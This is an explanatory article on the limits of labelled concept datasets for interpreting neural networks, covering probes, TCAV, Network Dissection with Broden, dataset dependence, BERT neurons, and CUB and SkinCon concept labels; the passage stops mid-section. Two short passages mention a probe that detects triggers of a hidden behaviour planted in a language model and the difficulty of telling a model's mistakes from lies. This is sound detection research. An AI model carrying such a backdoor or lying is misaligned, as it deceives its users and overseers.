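# Limits of labelled concept datasets for explaining neural networks

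## How labelled examples are used to explain a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. A training procedure adjusts millions or billions of internal settings until the outputs are good. Because nobody writes the rules by hand, the developers end up with a working system but no explanation of how it works. The field of interpretability tries to provide one, and many of its methods depend on examples that people have labelled.

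Explanations based on labelled examples use the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally for a given input. Researchers usually treat the activations of one layer as a vector, a list of numbers that also marks a point in a space with one dimension per number. In a common type of image network, the list has 768 entries for each small patch of the picture. Reading the entries one at a time explains little, because the unit that produces an entry often responds to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore often start from a concept, meaning a property of an input or of the network's own state, such as "striped" or "this statement is true". They gather examples with and without the concept, run them through the trained network, and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the two groups. The labelled examples make up a probing dataset.

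### Probes and concept vectors

The usual tool for finding the pattern is a probe, a small classifier that predicts the label from the activations. Alain and Bengio (2016) introduced the term in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* and compared probes to thermometers because they measure the network at one point without changing it. The simplest kind is the linear probe.

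Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, used such probes to look for the concept "true" in LLaMA-2, a family of language models from Meta. One of their datasets consists of sentences on a single template, "The city of [city] is in [country]", some true and some false, so an atlas settles every label. They fed the sentences to the model and recorded the activations at one place, which in the 13-billion-parameter version was layer 15, at the full stop. Call this list of numbers h. Fitting a linear probe means choosing W and b in the formula

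y = g(Wh + b)

Here W holds one weight for each activation, Wh is the weighted sum of the activations, b is a constant added to that sum, and g converts the result into a number between 0 and 1, the estimated chance that the sentence is true. A fitting procedure adjusts W and b to reduce the errors on the labelled sentences, while the network stays fixed. The fitted formula is then tested on labelled sentences that were not used in the fitting.

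Accuracy, the share of these held-out examples that the probe gets right, is misleading when a concept is rare. If the concept is present in 2 percent of examples (its base rate), a probe that always predicts "absent" is right 98 percent of the time. Many papers therefore report AUC, the chance that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. AUC is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

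The weights W also define a direction in the space of activations, called a concept vector, and the probe's score rises as h moves in that direction. Subtracting the average activation of the false sentences from that of the true ones also gives a concept vector, without any fitting.

v = μ₊ − μ₋

If a layer had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 1) for true sentences and (1, 1) for false ones, v would be (3, 0), and only the first number would separate the groups. Marks and Tegmark found that this difference of averages classified about as accurately as logistic regression, the usual fitting method, and that changing activations along it affected the model's true/false answers more. They suggest that when a second property varies in the data and its direction partly overlaps with that of truth, logistic regression tilts W to cancel the interference. W then separates the groups cleanly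 but is a worse guide to where the network represents truth.

Concept vectors can also help to explain a particular output. *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) presented a method called TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). Its standard example tests whether stripes matter to an image classifier's recognition of zebras. The user supplies photographs of striped things and a set of random photographs. Some of the experiments needed only 30 concept images from a search engine. A linear classifier separates the two sets' activations at a chosen layer, and the concept vector is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the striped side. For each zebra photograph, the method then computes the slope of the network's zebra score along that vector, which shows whether a tiny step towards "striped" would raise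 or lower the score.

TCAV score = zebra photographs with a positive slope ÷ all zebra photographs

If the slope is positive for 80 photographs out of 100, the score is 0.8. The size of the slope does not affect the score, so a weak influence counts as much as a strong one. Even a random set of photographs yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the training, typically 500 times with different random photographs, and discard the concept unless the scores differ consistently from 0.5.

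That check removes meaningless vectors, but a vector that passes may not represent the concept in its label, because it captures whatever the examples have in common. When Kim and colleagues used a vector built from photographs labelled "CEO" to rank pictures of stripes, the top three were pinstripes.

### Decodability and use

A high score on held-out data shows that a concept is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to work out the label. It does not show that the network uses that information. Belinkov (2021) treats this as one of the main limitations of probing in the review *Probing Classifiers*. The probe plays no part in producing the network's output, so its score measures a correlation. The score also depends on both the probing dataset and the network, so a figure like 87.8 percent is hard to interpret without a comparison.

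Probes can decode a concept from a network that has learned nothing. Alain and Bengio put probes on a network for recognising handwritten digits before any training, when its settings were still random. The probes' error rate fell from 8 percent to 2 percent as the images passed through the layers. The probes could identify the digits because the images already contained the necessary information and the random layers preserved enough of it.

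A probe may also memorise its task. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by giving every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that a probe can get the answers right only by memorising them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on this control task. For parts of speech (noun, verb and so on), a linear probe scored 97.2 percent on the real labels and 71.2 percent on the random ones, a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8 percent, a selectivity of only 4.5, so its high accuracy is much weaker evidence about the network.

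Even a selective probe may read something that the network ignores. To find out, researchers need a causal test: they change the concept's direction inside the network and observe whether the output changes. They can delete the direction by subtracting the part of h that lies along v,

h′ = h − (h·v / ‖v‖²) v

or add a multiple of v, which goes by the name of steering. Or they can copy activations from one input's run into another's, which is activation patching.

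Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, used patching on an image network that counts black shapes. In the final layers, a linear probe could read the count with over 90 percent accuracy from the activations of image patches containing shapes, yet replacing those activations with ones from a picture with a different count did not change the answer. In the middle layers, the probe was less accurate on the same kind of patches, but the replacement could change the answer from 1 to 2, so a researcher with only the probe scores would have picked the wrong layers.

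That was a small network with artificial pictures, but a similar gap exists in a language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) broke down the direction of a truth probe for Google's Gemma-2-9B using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a small number of active units, or features. Of the 100 features most closely aligned with the probe, only 12 were also among the 100 to which the model's true/false answer was most sensitive. Removing features on both lists flipped 13 to 27 percent of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that only the probe weighted heavily flipped 6 percent, and removing random features flipped 1 percent. On resampled data the gap was narrower, 10.5 percent against 5.9, so the probe-only features had some effect but were a poor guide to what drives the answer.

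Causal tests can also miss concepts that a network uses. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, point out that deleting a direction may change nothing because the network holds the same information elsewhere. They also note that it does not always matter whether the network uses a concept. A safety filter, for example, only has to detect the concept, whether or not the network relies on the direction used to detect it. They describe a linear probe that identified the inputs that trigger a hidden behaviour planted in a language model, with an AUC above 0.99.

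### Three limits of labels

A causal test can check a concept vector only after someone has found it. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) argue in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that probing is limited as a way to find these vectors. A probe needs a labelling function, which assigns the right label to each input. Building one may take substantial human effort for a single concept, and it works only for concepts that people have defined precisely enough to produce good data. Because researchers choose the concept before they collect the examples, probes can find only what researchers were already looking for.

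The last step is slightly too strong, because a vector built for one concept can reveal another, as happened with the pinstripes. But such discoveries depend on luck and on someone looking through ranked pictures, and they don't show how much remains unfound. A hundred successful probes show that a hundred concepts are decodable, but not whether those are most of the concepts the network uses or a small fraction of them.

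When researchers know which concepts they want and have labels for them, Barez and colleagues recommend supervised methods such as probes, which often beat sparse autoencoders at detecting a concept and at steering with it. For finding out what a network has learned, they prefer discovery methods, which search the activations for recurring patterns without concept labels. They expect discovery to be more useful in safety work, where unknown failures are a central worry. The division is sensible but less clear-cut than it sounds, because someone still has to work out what a discovered pattern stands for.

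Complaints about labelled data tend to run together three limits that call for different remedies: cost, coverage, and concepts that nobody can label.

Cost is the most ordinary. Almost anyone can recognise a striped object, while signs of eye disease in a retinal scan need a specialist, and the bill grows with every concept on the list. Cheap labels also contain errors, that is, departures from the ground truth (the correct label, as opposed to the one an annotator gave). How much harm they do depends on their pattern. Suppose that a share *a* of the examples labelled positive are really negative, that a share *b* of those labelled negative are really positive, and that the mistakes fall at random within each group. The difference of averages becomes

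(1 − a − b)(μ₊ − μ₋)

which is shorter than before but points the same way, as long as a and b add up to less than 1. More data can make up for that. If annotators instead tend to miss stripes in dark photographs, the vector for "striped" picks up brightness as well, and more labels from the same annotators will not remove it.

A dataset's coverage is the share of a network's concepts, and of the situations in which the network uses them, that the dataset can reveal. The dataset of city sentences, for example, leaves out negation. In it, truth correlates at 0.85 with the probability that the largest LLaMA-2 model assigns to the text. When Marks and Tegmark inserted "not" into the sentences, the correlation became −0.63, because after "The city of Paris is not in" the model still rates "France" as the most likely country. A probe fitted only to the plain sentences might have learned to detect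 likely text instead of truth, and testing it on more plain sentences would not have exposed the mistake. Adding negated sentences is an easy fix, but someone has to think of negation first.

Some concepts have no usable labels, often because nobody knows the answer. The concept "true" is clear enough, but no annotator can say whether it applies to "There was once life on Mars." The problem is worse where networks outperform people. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of predicting a protein's structure from its sequence, which people cannot do themselves.

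In other cases the label depends on the network's internal state. If a language model writes that Chicago is in Canada, anyone can mark the sentence as false, but it is harder to tell whether it is a mistake or a lie. Marks and Tegmark distinguish falsehoods that a model produces because it has no better answer from those it produces although it apparently has the right one. The sentence is the same either way, so an annotator who marks it "deceptive" is guessing about the network's internal state.

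The concept may also have no name. Barez and colleagues define a concept as a unit of information that recurs across contexts, and they do not require that people can name it. A chess network might treat a group of positions alike because of a pattern players have no term for, and people cannot sort examples by a pattern that none of them can describe.

Finally, a concept may go unlabelled because nobody thought to look for it. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identified fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them. Fingers are easy to label, but a list of concepts for telling fish apart would include fins and scales instead. This is strictly a failure of coverage and ends once someone notices the missing concept, but that can take a while. Researchers who trained a small network on modular addition (arithmetic that wraps around, like the hours on a clock) discovered only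 in retrospect that it used a Fourier transform, a technique for breaking a signal into waves. The technique was about two centuries old, but people do not normally use it to add.

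## Broden and the dependence of explanations on the dataset

The obvious way to fill gaps in a list of concepts is to add more concepts. In 2017 a group at MIT compiled a longer list for image networks, the Broadly and Densely Labeled Dataset (Broden), which became the usual choice for explaining these networks with labelled concepts.

Nearly all of Broden's labels came from earlier projects. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) merged five collections of pictures: ADE20K (everyday scenes), Pascal-Context and Pascal-Part (objects and their parts), OpenSurfaces (materials) and the Describable Textures Dataset. In most of these, annotators had outlined and named each thing. A program then gave every pixel one of eleven colour names. Because the collections used different vocabularies, the group merged synonyms, ignored distinctions such as "left" and "top", and dropped every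 label with fewer than ten images. A pixel labelled "left front cat leg" in Pascal-Part counts in Broden as "cat", "leg" and, if the cat is black, "black". *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) gives the total as 1,197 concepts. These include 584 kinds of object but only 47 textures and 32 materials.

### The labour behind the labels

Broden's main source is ADE20K, in which a single expert annotator outlined and named the objects in about 25,000 pictures (Zhou, Zhao and colleagues, 2016, *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*). The annotator built the list of names along the way, adding one whenever something new turned up, and ended with 3,169. At that point, one outlined object in 300 still needed a new name, so the list was incomplete. Many of the names occur only a few times, and Broden's minimum of ten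 images removes the rarest.

To measure consistency, the expert annotator labelled 61 of the pictures again after six months, and 82.4 percent of the pixels got the same label as before. The differences in the rest came almost equally from outlines drawn differently, objects named differently (the same patch was "snow" once and "ground" the other time) and objects missing from one of the two versions. Two outside annotators disagreed with the expert on 58.5 and 75 percent of the pixels. For the one who disagreed less, most of the disagreement came from objects left out.

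Some omissions follow a pattern. Adela Barriuso, a co-author of the ADE20K paper, had earlier labelled more than 250,000 objects for the SUN database, from which ADE20K took some of its pictures. In *Notes on image annotation* (Barriuso and Torralba, 2012), she says she skipped pictures full of things she could not name, such as laboratories, and did not label reflections in mirrors or anything behind a closed window or a cabinet's glass doors. An annotator needs rules like these to finish. But if a network recognises laboratories by a piece of equipment the annotator could not name, labels made this way will not reveal it.

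Many people can share the work, but this is expensive. *Microsoft COCO* (2014) reports that paid workers spent about 20,000 hours just marking which of 91 categories each picture in the dataset contained, before anyone drew an outline.

### Matching units to concepts

Bau and colleagues built Broden for Network Dissection, a method that attaches a concept to each unit of a convolutional network, the standard kind of image network at the time. Each unit scans the picture for one pattern and produces an activation map, a coarse grid of numbers that are high where the pattern appears.

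1. Run every Broden image through the network and record the unit's activation maps.
2. Find the threshold that only 0.5 percent of the unit's activations exceed, counting every position in every image.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its image and mark the pixels above the threshold.
4. For each concept, compare the marked pixels with the pixels that carry the concept's label.
5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, as long as that score is above 0.04.

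The score is the intersection over union (IoU), added up over all images with labels of the relevant type:

IoU = pixels both marked and labelled ÷ pixels marked, labelled or both

Suppose a small dataset has 10 million pixels, so that the threshold marks 50,000 of them, and the unit responds to lamps.

| Concept | Labelled pixels | Overlap with marked pixels | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| lamp | 30,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 ÷ 68,000 = 0.18 |
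| bedside table | 40,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 ÷ 85,000 = 0.06 |
| ceiling | 400,000 | 15,000 | 15,000 ÷ 435,000 = 0.03 |

The unit gets the label "lamp". "Ceiling" has the largest overlap with the marked area, but most of the ceiling lies outside it, which lowers its score. If "lamp" is removed from the list, the same unit in the same network is labelled a detector of bedside tables, with a score well above the 0.04 threshold. If "bedside table" is also removed, no concept passes and the unit counts as uninterpretable.

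Bau and colleagues acknowledged that a unit will score badly if its concept is absent from Broden, and they planned to add more concepts. A wrong label is worse than a low score, because nothing in the results distinguishes it from a correct one.

Rare concepts have a similar problem even when the dataset includes them. A unit always marks about 0.5 percent of the pixels. If a concept covers 0.01 percent of them, a unit that marked all of the concept's pixels would still score only about 0.01 ÷ 0.5 = 0.02. The labels a unit can receive therefore depend on how common each concept is in the probing dataset.

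The labels are not arbitrary. Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 units in one layer of a scene-recognition network with random mixtures of those units, which preserves all the information in the layer. The number of distinct concepts matched to a unit fell by 80 percent, so the original units match human concepts much better than chance would allow. They also asked paid raters to judge the labels of units that people had found interpretable. The raters accepted 71 percent of the labels in the last convolutional layer and 37 percent in the first, compared with 91 and 82 percent for descriptions written by people. Bau and colleagues attribute the low acceptance rate in the first layer to Broden's colours and textures, which described only a minority of the units there well.

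The cut-off of 0.04 is also lenient, since two areas of equal size can pass it with an overlap of about 8 percent. Even so, *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that only a small fraction of units pass the cut-off in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable, and that only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit. It also notes that the method does not test whether the network uses a unit in the way its label suggests.

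### One classifier, two datasets

Because Broden combines several datasets, researchers can use them separately to test how much the choice of photographs matters. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used ADE20K (19,733 images) and the Pascal photographs (10,103 images) separately to explain the same network, a classifier that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene.

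Their simplest method predicts the network's answer from the concepts labelled in a photograph, with a penalty that keeps the number of concepts small. The concepts with the largest weights form the explanation.

| Scene | Explanation from ADE20K | Explanation from Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Corn field | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
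| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

A researcher who had only Pascal would conclude that the network associates hockey arenas with toys and roads. The two datasets give different explanations partly because their base rates differ. Dogs appear in 12.0 percent of the Pascal images and 0.5 percent of the ADE20K images, which may be why the Pascal explanation of corn fields includes "dog". Base rates cannot account for every difference, because chairs are about equally common in both datasets (13.5 and 16.7 percent), yet "chair" helps to explain legislative chambers only with ADE20K. The photographs also differ in content. Pascal's bedroom photographs tend to be close views of a person or an animal on a bed, while ADE20K's show whole rooms.

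Network Dissection gave equally unstable results. Of the 123 units that received a label with both ADE20K and Pascal, 60 received very different labels (69 in the appendix). Unit 239, for example, was labelled a pool table detector with ADE20K and a horse detector with Pascal.

Such a unit may respond to both concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues considered this and rejected it, because only 7 of the 69 units score above 0.04 for both of their concepts. The unit-by-unit figures in the supplement to *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2023) make that check less convincing. A rare concept scores low whatever the unit does, which could explain why unit 239 scores only 0.011 for "horse" on ADE20K. Nine of the 69 units got the label "bus" from Pascal, and all nine score exactly zero for "bus" on ADE20K, where the label for a bus appears to be "autobus", so the check could not have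 recognised a bus detector among them. It is therefore unclear how many of the 69 units respond to several things, but either way one word from one dataset describes them poorly.

For TCAV, the method from the zebra example, Ramaswamy and colleagues built vectors for 32 concepts from each of two datasets, ADE20K and Pascal. The vectors worked well as probes, with a mean AUC of 0.92 on ADE20K and 0.88 on Pascal. They compared the two vectors for each concept using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The average similarity was 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in the accompanying table, and the similarity for "rock" was −0.024. Two random directions in a layer of 512 numbers, the size they used, usually have a similarity between −0.09 and 0.09, so the two vectors for the same concept were on average hardly more alike than random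 ones.

A low similarity does not prove that the two probes would disagree about a new photograph, because with so many dimensions, quite different directions can separate the same two groups. Low similarity matters more for TCAV, since two perpendicular vectors labelled "rock" can have slopes of opposite sign. Whether rocks count towards "mountain" then depends on which dataset the photographs came from.

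In the supplement, Ramaswamy and colleagues also measured how well each dataset suits the network. They reset the classifier's last layer and retrained it on the probing images to reproduce the original network's scene predictions. The retrained layer matched those predictions 75.7 percent of the time with ADE20K and 63.7 percent with Pascal. It had access to everything the network computes, whereas an explanation has only the labelled concepts, so they treated these figures as upper bounds on how much of the network's behaviour an explanation from each dataset can capture.

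They tested each method in a single setting, which for Network Dissection and TCAV was this scene classifier, so the exact figures may not hold for other networks. They advise choosing a probing dataset that resembles the network's training data, but admit that this is hard because few datasets have concept labels.

### Concepts that are harder to recognise than the scene

An explanation such as "bathroom, because of the toilet and the bathtub" suggests that the network first recognises those objects and then infers the bathroom from them. If so, the objects should be easier to learn than the scene. Ramaswamy and colleagues tested this by fitting a linear probe for each Broden concept to the activations of a standard image network.

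The probes were scored by average precision, which is high when a probe ranks the images that contain its concept near the top. Because rare concepts automatically get lower scores, the results were normalised to a common base rate of 1 in 365. The median was 7.6 percent for Broden's concepts and 37.5 percent for the scene classes. The gap was wider for a dataset of bird photographs. The bathroom class scored 43.3 percent, higher than the five concepts with the most weight in its explanation: toilet (39.9), shower (18.8), countertop (12.6), bathtub (11.1) and screen door (9.6).

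Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that easily learned concepts are necessary but not sufficient for a correct explanation, and they advise using only concepts that are more learnable than the class they explain. This advice is too strict as a general rule, though it is persuasive for the screen door, since a network that can hardly detect screen doors is unlikely to identify bathrooms by them. The comparison favours the scenes, because the scene classifier learned from about 1.6 million labelled photographs, while a concept needed only slightly more than ten positive examples to be included. The probes also read a late layer, where the network may no longer keep information about an object that it used earlier. And several weak cues can add up to a confident answer, so each concept on its own may be harder to detect than the scene. The result undermines the idea that the network first detects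 objects and then infers the scene from them, but only a causal test could show that a particular concept plays no part.

The same paper examines how many concepts a person can cope with. It reports a study of 125 paid participants, most of whom knew little about machine learning. Some saw a photograph with a list of 8, 16 or 32 concepts and ticked the ones they could see. Their ticks determined a score for each of four scenes, and the scene with the highest score was the predicted answer of the network. Other participants saw ten example photographs for each scene instead of a concept list.

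| Explanation | Median time per photograph | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 17.4 seconds | 71.7% | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 27.5 seconds | 61.0% | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 46.2 seconds | 56.8% | 63.6% |
| Example photographs | 11.6 seconds | no such task | 60.0% |

Longer concept lists took more time and led to more oversights without improving predictions. Individual results varied so much (standard deviations of 22 to 30 points) that the small advantage over example photographs means little. When participants chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, 82 percent preferred 8, 16 or 32, and 6 percent preferred 64. Ramaswamy and colleagues therefore set an upper limit of 32 concepts.

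The 32-concept limit is based mostly on what lay people said they preferred, and the paper suggests that developers looking for a fault might accept more concepts. The limit applies to a single explanation, not to the dataset behind it. A list of 32 concepts for all 365 scenes would be easy to read but would miss most of what the network has learned.

### Concepts that occur together

Datasets also differ in which concepts appear together. If most dogs in a dataset lie on sofas, a vector for "dog" will partly be a vector for "sofa". Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, call such vectors entangled. To study them, they created artificial images of coloured, patterned shapes, where they could control how often two concepts appeared together.

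When colour and shape varied independently in a network's training pictures, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When triangles were the only red shapes, the vectors were slightly similar. When red and triangle always appeared together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept.

A slight similarity between two concept vectors was enough to produce a false explanation. In the version where only triangles could be red, the network had to recognise striped triangles of any colour. TCAV gave high scores to "striped" and "triangle", as it should, but also to "red". The network correctly classified all 2,374 test images with striped triangles, so it probably did not rely on colour. "Red" scored high because its vector was similar to the one for "triangle".

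This kind of entanglement may come partly from the network itself, which learned from pictures with the same imbalance. Better probing data would not remove that part. Other overlaps come from the choice of negative examples. When Nicolson and colleagues built vectors for signs of skin cancer, their probes were 50 to 65 percent accurate with random skin images as negatives, and 60 to 75 percent accurate with images that experts had marked as lacking the sign. They warn that the choice of negatives can change what a vector means even though its label stays the same.

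Nicolson and colleagues recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts and considering that a high TCAV score for one concept may be due to another. This helps only if the dataset labels both concepts. Without labelled sofas, for example, researchers cannot compare the vector for "dog" with one for "sofa".

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) get around that difficulty in *Probing the Probes*, where they trained probes for 148 Broden concepts. For "horse", for example, they ran the probe on images without horses and collected 50 that it wrongly flagged. They then trained a second probe with those 50 images labelled as horses, so that its training data contained no real horses, and tested it on images with and without horses. Across the 148 concepts, the probes trained on false positives averaged 74 percent accuracy, compared with 81 percent for the normal ones. The vectors of the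 two kinds of probe had a mean cosine similarity of 0.62, higher than the 0.44 between "sink" and "toilet". Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that a large part of a normal probe's success comes from things that accompany the concept.

Some of that similarity follows from the setup, because the false alarms were the images on which the normal probe scored high. A few of the "horse-free" images may also contain a horse, given how often even ADE20K's expert overlooked objects. Even so, accuracy is not a reliable measure of what a vector represents, since a probe trained without any correct examples still reached a respectable 74 percent. One remedy in the paper is to check whether a probe responds where the concept appears in the image. This requires outlines rather than just a yes or no for each image, which makes the labels more expensive.

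*On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) reports that larger sets of concept images make the vector more stable from one run to the next, although TCAV scores can stay noisy because they count only the signs of the slopes. Adding more images of the same kind does not remove the vector's dependence on the choice of dataset. Sinha and Zhang's 2025 review, *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models*, still lists entangled concepts and the cost of human labels among the weaknesses of networks built around labelled concepts.

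### The same effect in a language model

Another approach, which might avoid these problems, is to look at what activates a unit before choosing a concept. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), which studied BERT, an early language model from Google. They fed it sentences, picked a neuron in the last layer (one of the 768 numbers BERT computes there), and read the ten sentences that activated it most strongly.

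The Quora questions that activated neuron 221 most strongly were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. The top sentences from Wikipedia began with a date and described events such as a Battle of Britain dogfight. The top sentences from novels were about people taking things out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat. Anyone who had used only one of these collections would have had a clear and apparently well-supported interpretation of the neuron.

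Neuron 221 was typical. Pairs of annotators examined 25 neurons, and in 80 percent of cases both found a pattern in the top ten sentences, compared with 14 percent for random groups of ten sentences. But the pattern changed with the source of the text, and neurons averaged 2.5 distinct patterns across four collections. Random directions in BERT's activations yielded patterns about as often as neurons did (82 percent), whereas in Bau and colleagues' image network, random mixtures of units lost most of their matches. This discrepancy may reflect an important difference between the networks or the tests. Network Dissection requires a match across a whole dataset, while ten sentences can share a topic simply because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations.

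Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to that similarity. Another cause is that each dataset occupies its own region of BERT's activation space, so the text furthest along any direction differs between datasets. Annotators also see patterns that are not there, and some reported far more patterns than others.

Directions with a stable meaning exist, but they are rare. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether the frequency of a word rises or falls steadily as a neuron's activation increases. This held for 23 to 30 percent of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9 percent in all four datasets. They advise testing every interpretation on several datasets.

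This seems to conflict with the advice of Ramaswamy and colleagues to use one dataset that resembles the training data. For a language model the two recommendations are nearly equivalent, because its training text comes from many sources. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) follows both by drawing its examples from the Pile, a large collection of smaller datasets. Its examples for each neuron come from at least two of these datasets, and it studies only neurons tied to the prediction of a particular next word, which are more likely to behave the same way across different kinds of text. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still return if a neuron reaches its highest activations in only one kind of text.

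## Bird and skin images and the cost of concept labels

Broden reused labels that other projects had already made. Researchers who want to explain a network that classifies bird species or skin diseases cannot use those labels, because a collection of street and kitchen images has no labels for bill shapes or blisters.

### Two datasets made from scratch

For birds, the usual choice is CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues describe in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs of 200 species. The vocabulary comes from an online tool for identifying birds and consists of 28 questions, such as what colour the belly is, with 312 possible answers in total. Each answer is a concept labelled as present or absent in each photograph, which makes about 3.7 million labels. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, supplied the labels. Five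 workers marked the position of each body part, but only one answered the questions about each photograph, as Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*.

*Multiclass Recognition and Part Localization with Humans in the Loop*, by the group that made CUB, includes an example in which a user takes 4.3 seconds to answer "Is the bill black?" At that speed, answering 28 questions about every photograph in CUB would take about 390 hours, or ten weeks of full-time work. This estimate is probably too low, since choosing among 15 belly colours takes longer than answering yes or no.

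*COCO Attributes*, a similar dataset of everyday objects, is the best guide to pay. It puts the cost of labelling 180,000 objects with 200 attributes at no more than $60,480, assuming $0.07 plus a fee for every 50 images. That is about a sixth of a cent per label, or roughly $6,000 for all of CUB. At 4.3 seconds a label, however, workers would earn about $1.20 an hour, so at that price they would have to be either very fast or very badly paid.

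Crowd workers are little help in labelling skin disease, where the concepts have names like "telangiectasia" and "lichenification". For *SkinCon* (2023), Daneshjou, Yuksekgonul and colleagues had two dermatologists choose 48 concepts from the profession's standard vocabulary. One dermatologist then labelled 3,230 images from the Fitzpatrick 17k collection and 656 from a second collection, and rejected another 460. This produced about 187,000 labels, a twentieth of CUB's total. At a minute per image, reviewing all these images would have taken the dermatologist more than 70 hours.

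Another dermatologist reviewed 323 images and agreed with 97.6 percent of the labels, but the screen showed only the concepts already marked as present, so the reviewer could not catch any that the first dermatologist had missed. Two more dermatologists labelled 956 images independently and agreed with the original labels 94 percent of the time. An average image has only about three of the 48 concepts, so if that figure counts every concept on every image, a validator who marked nothing would have agreed about as often.

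The shortage of examples is more serious. Redness appears in 2,139 of the 3,230 images, but burrows (the tracks of mites under the skin) appear in only 5. Daneshjou and colleagues found that their probes stopped improving at around 50 positive examples, so their experiments used only the 22 of 48 concepts that had that many. At the rate in this sample, finding 50 images with burrows would take about 32,000 usable images, nearly twice as many as Fitzpatrick 17k contains.

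### Models that need every label

A probe needs labels for one concept at a time. A concept bottleneck model, the kind of network for which researchers use CUB most, needs labels for all its concepts at once. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived the idea in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. An ordinary network goes straight from the photograph to the species. In a bottleneck model, one layer has exactly one unit for each concept, and the rest of the network receives only those units' values:

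ŷ = f(g(x))

Here x is the photograph, g estimates how likely each concept is to be present, and f predicts the species ŷ from these estimates. A user who sees that the model has the wing colour wrong can correct that one estimate and get a new prediction. This is much harder with a probe, because changing the activations along one direction may also change other concepts.

In the most accurate version for birds, training reduces two kinds of error together:

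total error = species error + λ × (error on concept 1 + error on concept 2 + …)

The number λ sets the weight given to the concepts. Since the sum covers every concept for every training photograph, each photograph needs a label for every concept. A concept without labels gets no unit, so f cannot use it.

Koh and colleagues acknowledge this drawback but argue that the labels can be worth the effort. On knee X-rays, where the concepts were ten signs of arthritis, a bottleneck model needed only a quarter of the training images to match a standard network. A doctor who is already examining the X-ray can also add the labels with little extra work. The argument is weaker for birds. The best bottleneck model got the species wrong 19.9 percent of the time, against 17.5 percent for the standard network, and with less training data the bottleneck model was only slightly ahead.

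CUB's labels were too noisy to use directly, so Koh and colleagues gave every photograph of a species the majority label for that species. If more than half of the crows had the label "black wings", every crow got it. They then dropped attributes that too few species had after this step, which left 112 of the 312. *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023) gives the threshold as ten species and the reason as a lack of positive examples to learn from. However, an attribute that only a few species share is especially useful for telling species apart. Because all birds of a species now had the same labels, the millions of answers were reduced to a table of 200 species by 112 attributes, which a birdwatcher could largely have filled in from a field guide.

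The vote removed many random mistakes but introduced a systematic one. Saralajew and colleagues found that the species label agrees with the worker's answer for the individual photograph only about 82 percent of the time. Some of the disagreements are workers' errors. In others, the bird's legs are behind a branch, or the bird is a female without the male's colours. *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026) tested such a model with people and had to use only photographs in which all the relevant body parts were visible.

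A model that reported only what is in the picture would therefore match about 82 percent of the species labels. The bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues matched about 97 percent. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that to reach this accuracy, a model must recognise the species by other cues and infer the attributes from it, whereas a bottleneck is meant to infer the species from the attributes. They also predicted the species from the workers' answers alone and got 37.5 percent right, while bottleneck models commonly exceed 70. They don't treat 37.5 percent as a strict limit, since a photograph can show shades that a yes-or-no answer leaves out. But the gap is large, and in a further test with labels by species, the scores for body, wing and tail concepts often depended on the bird's head.

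### How many labels one probe needs

Researchers who only want to probe an existing network need far fewer labels. De Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite (2025) provide the most direct evidence in *On the Performance of Concept Probing*, where they varied the amount and quality of the probing data. They used eight image networks, ranging from about 400,000 to 86 million parameters. Three classified drawings of trains, and the others handled everyday objects, clothes, scenes, birds and traffic signs. They probed each network for 10 or 11 concepts with five kinds of probe: two linear ones, a set of decision trees, a small neural network, and a version of that network that picks out the most useful units. Half of the examples in each set had the concept, and every result is an average of five runs.

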